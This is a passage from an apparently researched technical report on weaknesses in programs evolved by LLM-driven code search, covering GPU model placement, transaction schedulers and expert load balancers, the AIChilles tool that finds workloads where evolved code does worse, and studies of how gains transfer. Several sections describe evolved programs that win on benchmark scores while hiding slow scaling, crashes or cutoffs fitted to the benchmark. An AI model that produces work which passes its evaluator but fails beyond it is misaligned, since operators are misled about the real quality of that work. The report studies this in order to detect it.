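| One large, quiet model | OpenEvolve | L: 3/30 = 0.100 | P and Q: 13/60 = 0.217 | 0.217 |
| One small, busy model | Human | H: 12/78 = 0.154 | A and B: 12/60 = 0.200 | 0.200 |
| One small, busy model | OpenEvolve | A and H: 18/68 = 0.265 | B: 6/70 = 0.086 | 0.265 |

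The evolved rule halves the worst pressure on the first workload and raises it by about a third on the second. The order of the models alone causes both results, since OpenEvolve's program would return the human program's placements on both workloads if it sorted by demand and was otherwise unchanged.

OpenEvolve's program would still score higher than the human program on a benchmark made of these two workloads, even though one of the two placements got worse. The score, which is the inverse of the average worst pressure, would be 4.15 for OpenEvolve's program and 3.08 for the human program, a gain of 35%.

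A separate problem is that the penalty's strength depends on the overall level of traffic. Suppose GPU 1 has a pressure of 0.35 and GPU 2 has 0.10 but little cache left, and the next model would raise GPU 1 to 0.40 or GPU 2 to 0.42. OpenEvolve's formula gives 0.412 for GPU 1 and 0.423 for GPU 2, so the program correctly picks GPU 1. If all demands are ten times higher, every pressure also rises tenfold and GPU 1 is still the better choice, but the formula gives 5.2 for GPU 1 and 4.5 for GPU 2, so the program switches to GPU 2. The constant 0.1 therefore works only for a certain range of pressures. The human program picks GPU 2 at both levels, so in this example the evolved program loses its advantage but does no worse.

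Zhou and colleagues give a different explanation for Engram's program. Its repair step keeps a swap only if it immediately improves the placement, so the program cannot reach a best placement that is two swaps away if the first swap makes the worst GPU slightly worse. This familiar limit of local search explains how the program can miss the best placement, but the human program misses it too. To do worse than the human program, Engram's has to start from worse placements and fail to repair them. The researchers' later automated search found a weakness in all six evolved Prism programs. It also found more quality regressions on this task than on any other, but reported none in the Engram programs. The evidence that Engram's placements are worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that its program is slow.

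People can prove things about the human program, which is an advantage the score doesn't measure. Yu and colleagues sketch a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible placement. They consider the GPU that ends up with the worst pressure and the last model placed on it, which has demand d and weights w. C is a GPU's total memory, S is the cache space on the worst-pressure GPU just before that model arrived, and OPT is the worst pressure in the best possible placement.

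- The GPU had the lowest pressure in the cluster at that moment. The lowest pressure can't exceed total demand divided by total cache space, and OPT is at least as large as that ratio for all the models together. So the demand already on the GPU was at most OPT × S.
- The best placement also has to put this model somewhere, so d is at most OPT × (C − w).

Adding the two and dividing by the remaining space S − w gives a final pressure of at most OPT × (1 + C/(S − w)). The argument assumes that the least pressured GPU always has room for the next model. The limit is loose. In the first workload above, it allows five times the best pressure, while the human program reached about twice the best. But it covers workloads that nobody has tested, and there is no comparable result for the 456-line program.

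An operator who wants the evolved placements could also run the human program each time, compute the worst KVPR of each result, and use the better placement. This takes about M × G extra steps and ensures that the worst KVPR is never higher than the human program's, but it doesn't reduce the running time.

### When the load changes faster than the program

A placement program's speed matters because the set of models in use changes often. Yu and colleagues studied four records of real traffic and found that on average only 23% to 50% of the models were active at any time. The set of active models changed 54 times an hour on the calmest service (every 67 seconds) and 766 times an hour on the busiest (every 5 seconds). A model's traffic at a given hour also barely predicted its traffic at the same hour the next day, so an operator can't compute tomorrow's placements overnight.

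The cluster keeps its old placement until the program finishes running, which can leave the load unbalanced. In one Prism experiment with eight models on two GPUs and the placement scheduler switched off, one GPU was idle for about 200 seconds while the other was overloaded and had almost no cache left for new requests. Prism can carry out a new placement quickly. It loads even a 70-billion-parameter model in about 1.5 seconds and moves a small one between GPUs in tens of milliseconds. If the program took minutes to compute a placement, that computation would account for most of the delay.

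Not every change in traffic requires a new placement, though. When an idle model receives a request, Prism puts the model on the GPU with the lowest pressure, which takes one scan of the GPUs. It also averages demand over about a minute to smooth out short bursts. In a ten-minute run with eight models on two GPUs, Prism moved models between GPUs only three times, so a delay of a second or two would hardly have mattered.

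How much delay an operator can accept depends on how bad the old placement has become. Suppose a shift in load leaves it with a worst pressure of 0.100, and a new placement lowers this to 0.046 with the human program or 0.038 with an evolved one, as on the benchmark. While the evolved program runs, the old placement stays in use, with a worst pressure 0.062 higher than the evolved placement's. Once the evolved placement is in use, its worst pressure is 0.008 lower than the human program's. The evolved program therefore gives a lower average worst pressure only if its running time is less than about an eighth of the time between shifts (0.008/0.062).

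If the load shifts once a minute, the limit is just under 8 seconds. The estimates above put OpenEvolve's program well within that limit on 32 GPUs and slightly over it with 500 models on 128 GPUs. The load would shift at least six more times before Engram's program finished its first starting placement.

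## How do evolved transaction schedulers and load balancers fail outside the benchmark?

The evolved placement programs became slower because nobody timed them. The same explanation fits transaction scheduling, where evolved programs search much longer for a good order than the human-written program does and use far more memory. Expert load balancing is different because its evaluator did measure running time. One evolved program there took a shortcut that crashes on some inputs and balances others badly.

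### Conflicts and makespan

Two transactions conflict when they use the same record and at least one writes to it, so one has to wait for the other. The makespan, the time a whole batch takes, depends on which transactions wait for which others.

Suppose transactions A and B have four operations each, every operation takes one unit of time, and the database locks a record from its first use until the transaction ends. Both write to record x, A in its first operation and B in its last. If A gets x first, B does its other three operations while A runs, and the batch ends after 5 units. If B gets x first, A can't start until B has finished, and the batch takes 8 units.

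The human-written scheduler, Shortest Makespan First, fills each position by sampling waiting transactions (ten in the version Zhou and colleagues tested) and appending the one that lengthens the batch least. This tends to keep transactions that would block each other far apart. The scheduler never revises a choice and holds only one partial schedule at a time, so its running time and memory use are easy to predict.

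### A scheduler that stores every partial schedule

The program that AdaEvolve produced with GPT-5 replaces the sampler with a series of searches. It first builds tables of costs and several starting schedules. Beam search then extends a few partial schedules, keeping the best ones at each length. A* search keeps a queue of partial schedules and always extends the one with the lowest estimated total cost, which is its cost so far plus an estimate of the rest. A further stage removes part of a schedule and rebuilds it. According to Zhou and colleagues, these steps help on small workloads.

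Running time and memory use grow quickly with batch size. Each time the A* search extends a partial schedule, it ranks all the remaining transactions, whereas the human program samples ten. The evolved program also stores the cost of every partial schedule it has evaluated, using the full list of transactions as the key. Entries in the A* queue are just as large because each holds the schedule so far and the list of remaining transactions.

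The table gives rough estimates. The memory figures are based on 8 bytes for each transaction in a stored schedule, and the last column is based on an invented figure of 100 new partial schedules that the searches store at each position.

| Batch size | Human program: trials | A* search: rankings for one full schedule | Human program: schedule in memory | Evolved program: stored schedules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
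| 500 | 5,000 | about 125,000 | 4 KB | 100 MB |
| 5,000 | 50,000 | about 12.5 million | 40 KB | 10 GB |

When a batch is ten times larger, the number of trials and the memory used grow tenfold for the human-written program and a hundredfold for the evolved one.

The A* search limits how many partial schedules it may extend, but this doesn't fully solve the problem of large batches. Each extension adds one transaction, so a full schedule of 5,000 transactions needs nearly 5,000 extensions. With a fixed limit of 2,000, for example, the search could finish a batch of 500 but never one of 5,000, and most of the time it spent on the larger batch would be wasted. Raising the limit with the batch size would also increase the running time.

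The human program is also somewhat less efficient than it looks. In the code that Zhou and colleagues print, each trial copies the schedule so far and re-evaluates all of it, so the running time probably grows with the square of the batch size even though the number of trials doesn't. The Berkeley version evaluates only the effect of adding the new transaction. Zhou and colleagues list the human program's memory use as O(N) and that of a different AdaEvolve scheduler, written by Claude Opus 4.6, as O(N²). Both figures are plausible for memory.

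Zhou and colleagues expect the worst delays in a live database when many transactions compete for the same records, because the program may then explore many similar schedules when the database is already under strain. The stored schedules also compete with the database for memory. Their automated search found five separate time weaknesses and four memory weaknesses in this program, but their case study uses the code to explain the growth and reports no measured slowdown.

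### A trial limit that restarts

The evolved scheduler also has a repair loop that tries small changes to a finished schedule. The loop stops after T trials, but it sets the count back to zero whenever a trial shortens the batch. T therefore limits only consecutive failures. If the loop finds K improvements, it can run for up to

(K + 1) × T trials,

which is T for each improvement and another T before it gives up.

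The loop eventually ends, because each improvement saves at least one unit of simulated time. But K depends on the batch. Suppose T is 100 and a schedule of 500 transactions allows 40 improvements. The loop can then take 4,100 trials. If a schedule of 5,000 transactions allows 400 improvements, the loop can take 40,100 trials, and each trial scores a schedule ten times as long, so the repair could take about a hundred times as long. Without the reset, the loop would stop after 100 trials on any batch, but it would miss some improvements.

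The extra work in the scheduler that Engram produced is more predictable. In the code that Zhou and colleagues print, the scheduler keeps the human sampler but tries 40 candidates per position instead of ten and builds seven schedules instead of one, so it runs 28 times as many trials at any batch size. It then repairs its best three schedules with local searches. An operator could still find a 28-fold slowdown unacceptable, but would see it in the first test on a small batch.

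### With and without a stated limit

In their first paper, Cheng and colleagues ran OpenEvolve on the same task under two sets of rules.

Under the online rules, the database schedules transactions as they arrive. The scheduler must run in O(n) time, can't change an order once it has fixed it, and knows only which records are likely to be popular, not what each transaction will read or write. The search started with a scheduler that picks at random, arrived at Shortest Makespan First, and found nothing better. Cheng and colleagues think the models had probably seen the published algorithm in training, so the result is weak evidence that the search can discover new algorithms. The result does agree with earlier human work, in which more elaborate methods such as hill climbing and simulated annealing did no better under these constraints.

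The offline rules, meant for databases that plan whole batches in advance, drop the time limit. They led to the program that tries every transaction in every position. It first sorts the transactions by number of writes and then by length, and after the insertions it tries swapping random pairs. The O(n²) label describes a single pass, but the program repeats the pass for as long as it finds improvements, so it has no fixed limit on its running time either.

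In their second paper, Cheng and colleagues report that a new offline program cut makespan by 60%, though one summary in that paper still gives 34%. The first paper gave 34% in its text and 20% in its table. The 60% is probably the rise in the best run's score, since OpenEvolve's average score with GPT-5 was 4,239, which is 56% above the human program's 2,725. If the score is inversely proportional to makespan, a 60% cut in makespan would have raised the score by 150%. A 60% higher score would mean a makespan about 37% shorter, so the new result may be close to the earlier 34%.

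The new program closely resembles the one in which Zhou and colleagues found nine weaknesses. Both came from GPT-5, use beam search, store the cost of every schedule they evaluate, and refine each schedule until no change helps. In the code that Cheng and colleagues print, storing the costs may not save time, because the lookup uses `setdefault`, and Python computes that function's arguments before the lookup. The program would therefore recompute every cost and discard the result if it already had one. The printed code is abbreviated, so the real program may avoid this, but a score based only on makespan would not reveal the repeated work.

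Cheng and colleagues present as a success roughly the same design that Zhou and colleagues present as a weakness, and both can be right. Cheng and colleagues say that they lifted the O(n) limit and name the kind of database for which this makes sense, so readers can check whether their own database can wait for the schedule. When Zhou and colleagues reran AdaEvolve, the evolved program beat the human program by 4,081 to 2,725, but the scores don't show that the human program was built to run in O(n) time and the evolved one wasn't. An engineer who relied on the scores alone could put an offline scheduler into an online database.

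This also makes the comparison somewhat unfair to both programs. The human scheduler gets no credit for its speed, and the evolved one does badly on a time test that was not part of its task. A better comparison for offline use would give both the same running time, for instance by running the human sampler a few hundred times with different random choices and keeping its best schedule.

Declaring a limit is only a first step, because some candidates broke the O(n) limit anyway, and no one could have detected this from the makespan alone. An operator also can't determine how much memory a program needs from a declared running time of O(n²).

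### How the load balancer crashes

The GPUs that run a mixture-of-experts model have a fixed number of slots. Every expert gets one slot, and extra copies of the busy experts fill the rest. The copy of an expert in each slot is called a replica.

DeepSeek's human-written program fills the spare slots one at a time, giving each new copy to the expert with the highest load per current copy. If copies share traffic equally, no other allocation can give the busiest replica a lower load. Suppose another allocation keeps every replica at a load of T or less. The greedy rule would give an expert more copies than that allocation does only if the expert's replicas were already at T or below and still the busiest, which means every replica would already be at T or below.

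At this stage, then, a new program can match the human rule's balance but not beat it. It can be faster, though, and the load-balancing score rewards speed. The program that AdaEvolve produced with Claude Opus 4.6 fills the last slots in batches of 20. It works out the load per copy once per batch, lists the busiest experts, and gives each of them one more copy. Zhou and colleagues found that it crashes on a model with 8 experts and 288 replicas:

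1. The program has a batch of 20 slots to fill.
2. It asks for the 20 busiest experts, or for all of them if there are fewer than 20. It gets a list of 8.
3. It goes through the 20 slots and takes one expert from the list for each. The first eight slots work.
4. For the ninth slot it looks up a ninth entry, which doesn't exist, and crashes.

The evolved code handles a short list when it builds the list but not when it uses it. The human-written program can't fail this way because it picks a single expert each time.

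The fault doesn't depend on the test case's odd total of 288 replicas for eight experts, an average of 36 copies each. With eight experts, nine slots left over for the final stage are enough to crash the program. The number 288 probably comes from the evaluator, which appears to fix the number of replicas. Some real models do have this few experts. Mistral's open model Mixtral 8x7B, for example, has eight in each layer.

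### Why batches also give worse balance

Even when the batched program doesn't crash, it can assign copies badly because the loads it uses are out of date after the first copy in each batch. It can give each expert only one copy per batch, however busy that expert is, while the greedy rule can give a very busy expert several copies in a row.

In a small example with invented loads, four experts share seven slots, so three are spare. The batched program fills all three in one batch.

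| Expert | Load | Copies, one at a time | Load per copy | Copies, batched | Load per copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 4 | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| B | 30 | 1 | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 1 | 28 | 2 | 14 |
| D | 22 | 1 | 22 | 1 | 22 |

The greedy rule gives all three spare slots to A because A is the busiest expert each time. The batched program lists A, B and C and gives one slot to each. Its busiest replica carries a load of 60, twice as much as under the greedy rule, while B's and C's copies carry little. Both allocations are valid, so an evaluator that only checks for errors would accept either.

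Zhou and colleagues measured the balance on new workloads and found that the evolved program fell further behind as the numbers of experts and layers grew. They argue convincingly that more experts mean more near-ties and more busy experts, so the outdated list is wrong more often. They also argue that the error repeats in every layer and adds up. That would be true of a total, or of a score that depends on the worst layer, but if the score averages over the layers and each has the same error, adding layers should not change it.

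They also found a memory weakness in this program, reporting memory use of O(LEB + LR), compared with O(LEB) for the human-written program. L is the number of layers, E the number of experts, B the most copies any expert has, and R the number of replicas. But R can't be larger than E × B, so the two formulas give the same growth rate. The weakness must come from a constant factor, such as the extra copies the program makes when moving data between devices.

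The Berkeley load balancers might have a related problem in the next stage, which assigns the replicas to GPUs. Their snake pattern depends only on the rank of each replica's load, not on how much larger one load is than the next. For two GPUs with four slots each and replicas with loads of 20, 4, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 1, the snake pattern gives totals of 29 and 11. DeepSeek's rule, which puts each replica on the less loaded GPU that has room, gives 24 and 16. Such uneven replica loads should be rare if the previous stage has made enough copies of the busiest expert. On the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues measured the same balance for both methods. Combining the snake pattern with a poor choice of copies, like the batched one, could add the two faults together.

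### What timing at one size can show

The evaluators for load balancing and table reordering do score running time, but only on fixed inputs, so they measure how fast a program is on those inputs but not how its running time grows with input size.

Suppose program A takes 0.01 milliseconds per item, and program B takes 0.00001 milliseconds times the square of the number of items.

| Items | Program A | Program B |
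|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 ms | 2.5 ms |
| 5,000 | 50 ms | 250 ms |
| 50,000 | 0.5 s | 25 s |

An evaluator that runs only 500 items prefers B. To detect the problem, it would have to time each program at two sizes, n₁ and n₂, and compare the times t₁ and t₂:

growth exponent ≈ log(t₂/t₁) ÷ log(n₂/n₁)

Going from 500 to 1,000 items doubles A's time and quadruples B's, so the exponents are 1 and 2. Real timings are noisier. Cheng and colleagues had to isolate their load-balancing runs from other work on the machine, and DeepSeek's program took 540 milliseconds in their first paper but 693 in their second.

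A speed gain at one size can carry over to others. DeepSeek's program searches through the GPUs for every replica it places, while the snake pattern calculates the right GPU directly, so the snake pattern's advantage should grow on larger clusters. The score doesn't show whether a gain is of this kind or like B's.

Time limits also catch only programs that are too slow on the benchmark's own inputs. In one table-reordering run that Cheng and colleagues describe, a candidate hit a 600-second limit on the benchmark tables, and a repaired version that took 2.6 seconds became the best program of the run.

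### A cutoff at 4,000 rows

The evolved table-reordering program in the first Berkeley paper uses a row limit that may have been fitted to the benchmark. The human program finds the repeated value that would save the most text, groups the rows with that value, and then does the same for the remaining rows, which takes many rounds. The evolved program saves time by limiting the number of rounds. It splits the table in half repeatedly until no part has more than 4,000 rows. It then goes through each part row by row and moves the columns that match the previous row to the front. It reuses about as much text as the human program and runs three to four times as fast.

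In the second paper, the cutoff is 5,000 rows, and the program again groups rows that share a value. As printed, though, it splits a larger table before the grouping takes effect, so rows in different parts can't become neighbours. This matters more as tables grow. The program splits a table of a million rows into 256 parts of about 3,900 rows each. If a value occurs in 256 rows spread evenly over the table, each part has one of them, and the language model can't reuse that text. In a table below the cutoff, the program could put all 256 rows together, and the model could reuse the text 255 times.

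The search may have settled on 4,000 because it suited the five benchmark tables, but this is a guess. Programs were scored only on those tables, so the search would have kept any cutoff that scored well on them. But programmers often use such cutoffs, and the human program also stops its search early. The change to 5,000 suggests that the exact value isn't critical, although the second paper also gave running time much less weight in the score. Cheng and colleagues report results only for the five tables, and Zhou and colleagues, who tested other evolved programs for this task, don't discuss a cutoff. One could easily test this directly by running the program with several cutoffs on tables well below and well above 4,000 rows and checking whether reuse drops on the large ones.

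## How common are hidden weaknesses in evolved programs, and how are they found?

Comparing evolved code with the original line by line requires an expert, and a $15 search produces programs faster than anyone could review them this way. Zhou and colleagues therefore built AIChilles, an open-source tool that looks for workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the human-written one it would replace. They ran it on 30 evolved programs and found 49 distinct weaknesses, including the ones in the transaction scheduler and the load balancer. The weaknesses appeared across tasks, frameworks and models, but their number gives little indication of how often a user would encounter one.

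### Four conditions for a weakness

Heuristics are awkward to test because nobody knows the right answer. A tester can't tell whether a schedule for 5,000 transactions is as short as possible, only whether another program finds a shorter one. AIChilles gets around this by using the human program P as the reference on every input. It runs both programs on the same workload w and records the quality q, running time t and peak memory use m of each, with a prime for the evolved program P′ and the symbol ⊥ for a crash or an invalid result. As formulas, the four kinds of hidden weakness are:

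| Type | Condition |
|---|---|
| Correctness | P′(w) = ⊥ and P(w) ≠ ⊥ |
| Time | t′ > F_t × t |
| Memory | m′ > F_m × m |
| Quality | q′ < q |

Zhou and colleagues give no values for the user-chosen factors F_t and F_m. Their website, *AIChilles Risk Discovery*, describes a time weakness only as a program becoming "dramatically slower" on larger workloads. The closest they come to a number is in their instructions for a simpler comparison agent, which had to find programs that were "significantly slower" or lost more than 5% in quality. They confirmed both tools' findings with the same conditions, so the quality condition may have had a 5% margin in practice. The instructions also list a timeout under both correctness and time, so one very slow run might count twice.

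The missing values matter because 36 of the 49 weaknesses concern time or memory. For example, OpenEvolve's placement program takes about G times as many steps as the human program on G GPUs. The tool's instructions suggest trying clusters of 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. If running time is proportional to the number of steps, this program has a time weakness at 16 GPUs and above when F_t is 10, but at none of the suggested sizes when F_t is 100.

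### Working out which workloads are valid

Evaluators rarely come with a list of the inputs that a program must handle, so AIChilles first parses the evaluator's code and collects the constants, default values and literal arguments that might describe a workload. This step is mechanical and returns the same list every time. When the researchers asked a language model to find the parameters without such a list, the number it found on the placement task varied widely between attempts.

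A language-model agent then reads the list and the source code, gives each parameter a range, and works out which combinations are valid. For example, in model placement, no model may be larger than a GPU's memory. Without that rule, the tool would report crashes on workloads that no program could handle. The agent writes a sampler, which generates workloads within these limits. AIChilles tests the sampler on the human program and returns any error message to the agent for correction. No sampler needed more than one correction.

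This procedure favors the human program. If the human program crashes on a workload, AIChilles treats the crash as a fault in the sampler, so the evolved program gets no credit for running that workload without crashing.

The procedure also limits what the tool can find. The agent must keep a parameter fixed if the evaluator's scoring code depends on its value, and the instructions give the number of replicas in load balancing as an example. The number of GPUs seems to fall under the same rule, so AIChilles can't test how an evolved load balancer performs on a larger cluster. This may be one reason it found few weaknesses on that task. But the agent may vary constants that appear only in the human program, so some tests use configurations that the original programmers never planned for.

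### The search

AIChilles divides its budget equally among four agents, one for each type of weakness. Zhou and colleagues found that a single agent, once it had caused a crash, kept proposing similar crashes. On placement and transaction scheduling, it found only one type of weakness where the separate agents found three. Each agent repeats the following steps:

1. It takes a stored workload and changes it into several new ones that should make its type of weakness worse.
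2. The tool runs the evolved program on each new workload and counts how often every line of code executes.
3. If the counts resemble those of an earlier run, the tool drops the workload and saves itself a run of the human program.
4. Otherwise it runs the human program too and checks all four conditions.
5. It files the workload in an archive, whether or not the workload met a condition.

The archive uses MAP-Elites, a method that sorts workloads into cells by how the evolved program behaved and keeps only the workload in each cell with the largest gap between the two programs. An agent can therefore start its next attempt from a near miss, and a single large failure can't displace the workloads in other cells. AIChilles also saves the best workloads for each task and replays them on the next evolved program for that task.

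### Why line counts work better than the alternatives

A search for varied failures needs a way to tell whether two workloads are really different. The distance between their parameters can be misleading, because a program may behave differently on nearly identical workloads and the same way on very different ones. On a full batch of 20 slots, AdaEvolve's load balancer works with 20 experts but crashes with 19. It behaves the same way with 200 experts as with 20.

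Path coverage, a standard measure in software testing, records which parts of the code a run reaches. It distinguishes the crash from the normal run but misses most problems of scale. Suppose a line in a scheduler runs n² times for a batch of n transactions. It runs 2,500 times for a batch of 50 and 25 million times for a batch of 5,000. Path coverage treats the two batches as equivalent because they reach the same code, even though the line's execution counts differ by a factor of 10,000.

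Zhou and colleagues compared the three measures and found the largest number of distinct weaknesses using line counts. This fits the kinds of weaknesses they found, most of which involve code that does its ordinary work too many times or stores too much while doing it.

AIChilles also uses line counts to group workloads into distinct weaknesses. For every workload that meets a condition, it finds the function whose lines account for most of the run, called the trigger function. Workloads with the same type of weakness and the same trigger function count as one weakness. An agent then writes a short explanation of the cause, but it does not decide whether the weakness exists. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations sometimes describe a nearby symptom instead of the real cause.

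The grouping makes the total depend on how a program is divided into functions. A program written as one function could have at most one distinct weakness of each type, so a long program with many helper functions has more chances to add to the count. The trigger function may also not be the faulty one. If a program spends most of its time sorting and then crashes in a short function afterwards, the sorting function dominates the counts, and two unrelated crashes could be grouped together.

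### What AIChilles found

The 30 programs cover every combination of five tasks, three frameworks (OpenEvolve, AdaEvolve and Engram) and two language models (GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6). For each combination, Zhou and colleagues tested the program with the highest benchmark score.

| Type of weakness | Number | Where it was concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 25 | About 12 in transaction scheduling |
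| Memory | 11 | Four in one transaction scheduler, none in Engram's programs |
| Correctness | 7 | Both AdaEvolve's and Engram's programs had some |
| Quality | 6 | More in model placement than in any other task, none in Engram's programs |

The programs have an average of 1.6 weaknesses each, but the weaknesses are unevenly spread. AdaEvolve's transaction scheduler written by GPT-5 has nine, while its load balancer written by the same model has none. The researchers' descriptions of individual tasks imply that at least 11 of the 30 programs have a weakness: all six placement programs, at least three transaction schedulers, at least one load balancer, and at least one multi-cloud transfer program. The true number could be much higher.

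Engram's programs had fewer weaknesses than those of the other two frameworks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because Engram stays closer to the human code. It does in transaction scheduling, where Engram kept the human sampler and one of AdaEvolve's schedulers uses simulated annealing instead. Simulated annealing is a general-purpose optimisation method that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it accepts. But the explanation doesn't fit model placement, where Engram's program is ten times as long as the original.

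These comparisons rest on very few programs. Each pairing of a framework with a model has one program per task, and the searches are random, so repeating one could return a program with quite different faults. If AdaEvolve's search with GPT-5 had returned a sound transaction scheduler, the total would have been 40, and the frameworks would have differed much less. The order of testing could also matter, because programs tested later face workloads that exposed weaknesses in earlier ones.

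AIChilles's time measurements may also make evolved programs look too slow. To count executed lines, it uses Python's tracing function, which interrupts a program at every line and can make loop-heavy code several times slower. In the published pseudocode, the evolved program's time comes from this traced run, while the human program runs without tracing. If the actual tool does the same, a low F_t would produce some false alarms. The tool may well time the programs separately, though, and some of the slowdowns are clear from counting the steps in the code.

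### Comparison with other ways of testing

Zhou and colleagues compared AIChilles with four other methods. They gave each method a budget of six hours, ran it five times with different random seeds, and averaged the results. The costs below are for model placement.

| Method | How it chooses workloads | CPU hours | Language-model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draws every parameter independently from its range | 5.8 | none |
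| Mutational | Alters the workload with the largest gap so far, changing numbers by up to 20% | 6.0 | none |
| Property-based | Looks for a counterexample to the claim that the evolved program never does worse | 6.7 | none |
| Single agent | Asks one language model to look for all four types | 1.2 | $10.24 |
| AIChilles | Uses four agents and line counts | 2.4 | $8.95 |

AIChilles found more distinct weaknesses of every type than the other methods did. It found up to 12 time weaknesses in transaction scheduling, while no other method found more than three on any task. The difference was smallest for crashes, which random changes or a single agent sometimes caused too. On three of the five tasks, AIChilles found its final set of weaknesses within 20 to 30 minutes, which is fast enough for an operator to run it on every new program.

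The researchers generously gave the other methods the parameter ranges that AIChilles had worked out, but their way of counting successes was less generous. They distinguished weaknesses by which functions dominate the line counts, and AIChilles is the only one of the five methods that actively looks for new line counts. A method that found a single disastrous workload would get one point. The researchers also left out existing tools built to find slow inputs, such as SlowFuzz and PerfFuzz, which seem the natural comparisons because half of the weaknesses concern time.

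AIChilles found quality weaknesses, but none of the other methods, including random testing, found any. The random testing result helps estimate how common these weaknesses are. If n randomly drawn workloads produce no failures, the failure rate for workloads drawn this way is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Zhou and colleagues don't report n, but if each comparison took one second, six hours would allow 21,600 of them, and finding no failures would put the rate below about 0.014%. That would mean the quality weaknesses are real but require rare combinations of parameters. The researchers similarly attribute the difficulty of finding them to the way several parameters have to line up.

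That conclusion may be too optimistic. Random draws from a wide range don't resemble the traffic of a real cluster, where a combination that is rare in random tests could be common. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' own measurements of the load balancer, which show it falling steadily further behind as the numbers of experts and layers grow. Random testing should have drawn plenty of workloads with many experts and layers. Perhaps the measurements started from a workload that was already bad, or the losses on typical workloads stayed under a 5% margin.

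### Why 49 weaknesses do not give a failure rate

A search for bad inputs can prove that they exist but not how often they occur, because it is designed to find failures. *Blackbox Performance Analysis of LLM-based Network Control* (2026) presents a similar search for controllers of computer networks and proposes, as future work, generating bad inputs that stay within a target distribution of workloads. This would be a partial remedy, since testers could exclude failures that no user would ever see.

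AIChilles also records only the cases where the evolved program does worse. If an evolved program returned better answers on 990 of 1,000 workloads and worse answers on the other ten, AIChilles would report one quality weakness, or several if the ten workloads had different trigger functions. It would not report the 990 improvements. The time condition likewise ignores whether the extra time produced better answers.

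Human-written heuristics also perform badly on some inputs. *Finding Adversarial Inputs for Heuristics using Multi-level Optimization* (Namyar, Arzani and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaOpt, a tool that uses a mathematical solver to find the inputs on which a heuristic falls furthest behind the best possible answer or another heuristic. Namyar and colleagues applied it to a human-written heuristic that was already choosing routes in a production network, and found realistic demands for which it needed 30% more capacity than the best solution. They then used these inputs to improve the heuristic, which made its gap 12.5 times smaller.

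The AIChilles study therefore needs a control group. Researchers could swap the two programs and count the inputs on which the human program does worse, but they would surely find many quality weaknesses, since the evolved program usually wins on the benchmark. A more useful control would be a set of improvements that engineers wrote by hand for the same tasks. If AIChilles also found an average of 1.6 weaknesses in these programs, its results would suggest that replacing any simple heuristic with a complicated one is risky. Zhou and colleagues did not run this test, so their study can't separate the effect of the AI search from the effect of added complexity.

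*Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence that the search itself is partly to blame. When a language model was shown the inputs on which its heuristics did badly and told why, it produced heuristics with a worst case about 28 times better than those from FunSearch, an earlier code-search system from Google DeepMind. They also did better on average and ran no more slowly. Because this information let the model avoid most of the worst-case loss, the loss wasn't simply a tradeoff for better average performance.

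### Studies that measure a rate

As of October 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the AIChilles study. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) provides the closest thing to a failure rate for evolved code. Gallego ran searches on 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks for Apple GPUs, using Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Each search kept one program at a time and replaced it whenever a new one scored higher. After each search, he tested the final program on one configuration the search had never run, such as a larger problem or a different set of cryptographic parameters.

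Of the 65 completed searches, 53 returned a program at least 5% faster than the starting program on the benchmark. These 53 programs performed as follows on the held-out configuration.

| Held-out result, compared with the starting program | Programs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5% faster | 37 | 70% |
| About as fast | 4 | 8% |
| 3% to 12% slower | 8 | 15% |
| Three to four times slower | 2 | 4% |
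| Wrong results | 2 | 4% |

Gallego reports that 16 of the 53 gains (30%) failed to transfer. Four of those 16 programs were no worse than the starting program, and for two of the four, the hardware was already running close to its limit, so no program could have been much faster. The other 12 (23%) did worse than the starting program, and this is the closest figure to a rate of hidden weaknesses. Some of the small slowdowns could be timing noise, and only four programs (8%) failed badly.

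These percentages can be read as rates because Gallego fixed the test before he looked at the programs. A search like the one in AIChilles, which can look for the worst configuration, would probably have found weaknesses in more than 23% of them. But he chose the held-out configurations to differ from the benchmark, so the figures don't give the chance of failure in ordinary use. With 53 programs, sampling error alone makes the 30% figure uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction.

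Evolved designs for computer processors did better in *Agentic Architect* (2026). The searches produced prefetchers, which predict what data a processor will need next, cache management rules, and branch predictors, which predict which branch a program will take. The searches scored each design on 58 or 64 recorded workloads, and the researchers then tested the winners on 127 or 155 others. The best evolved prefetchers kept their lead on the new workloads. The best evolved cache design gave a speedup of 4.0% on them, compared with 1.7% for Mockingjay, an existing design. Only an evolved branch predictor lost its lead. It was 0.12% faster than the design it was compared with on the workloads used in the search, but 0.7% slower on the new ones.

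A lead of 0.12% is very small, so this result is encouraging. The dozens of training workloads may explain it, since the systems benchmarks have as few as five. However, the researchers report averages over all the held-out workloads, and an average can rise while a few workloads get much worse, so AIChilles might still find weaknesses in these designs.

Often a gain shrinks on held-out data but does not become a loss. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The evolved probes improved less on the test data than on the search's own measurements. The team usually ran a small search, worked out why the held-out results lagged behind, and only then started a larger one.

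### AI-written code without a score to chase

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) found little sign that language models write fragile code whether or not they are part of an evolutionary search. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten standard Linux programs, including `grep` and `make`, from the published manuals. The researchers then fuzzed both the new and the human-written versions, which means they ran them on random and mutated input. The AI versions were typically as reliable as the human ones and often more so. They had fewer memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, but more hangs, such as infinite loops.

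These agents worked from a written specification and a list of tests, and a person settled any ambiguity. They were not rewarded for outperforming the human program on any measure. The result is consistent with selection by score causing many of the weaknesses in evolved programs, but the human supervision, the newer model and the different kind of software could each also explain the difference. This kind of fuzzing also detects only crashes and hangs, so Shafique and colleagues would have missed a version of `grep` that returned the right lines but took ten times as long on a large file. Slow programs of that sort make up half of what AIChilles found.

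## Do longer searches and stronger models widen the gap?

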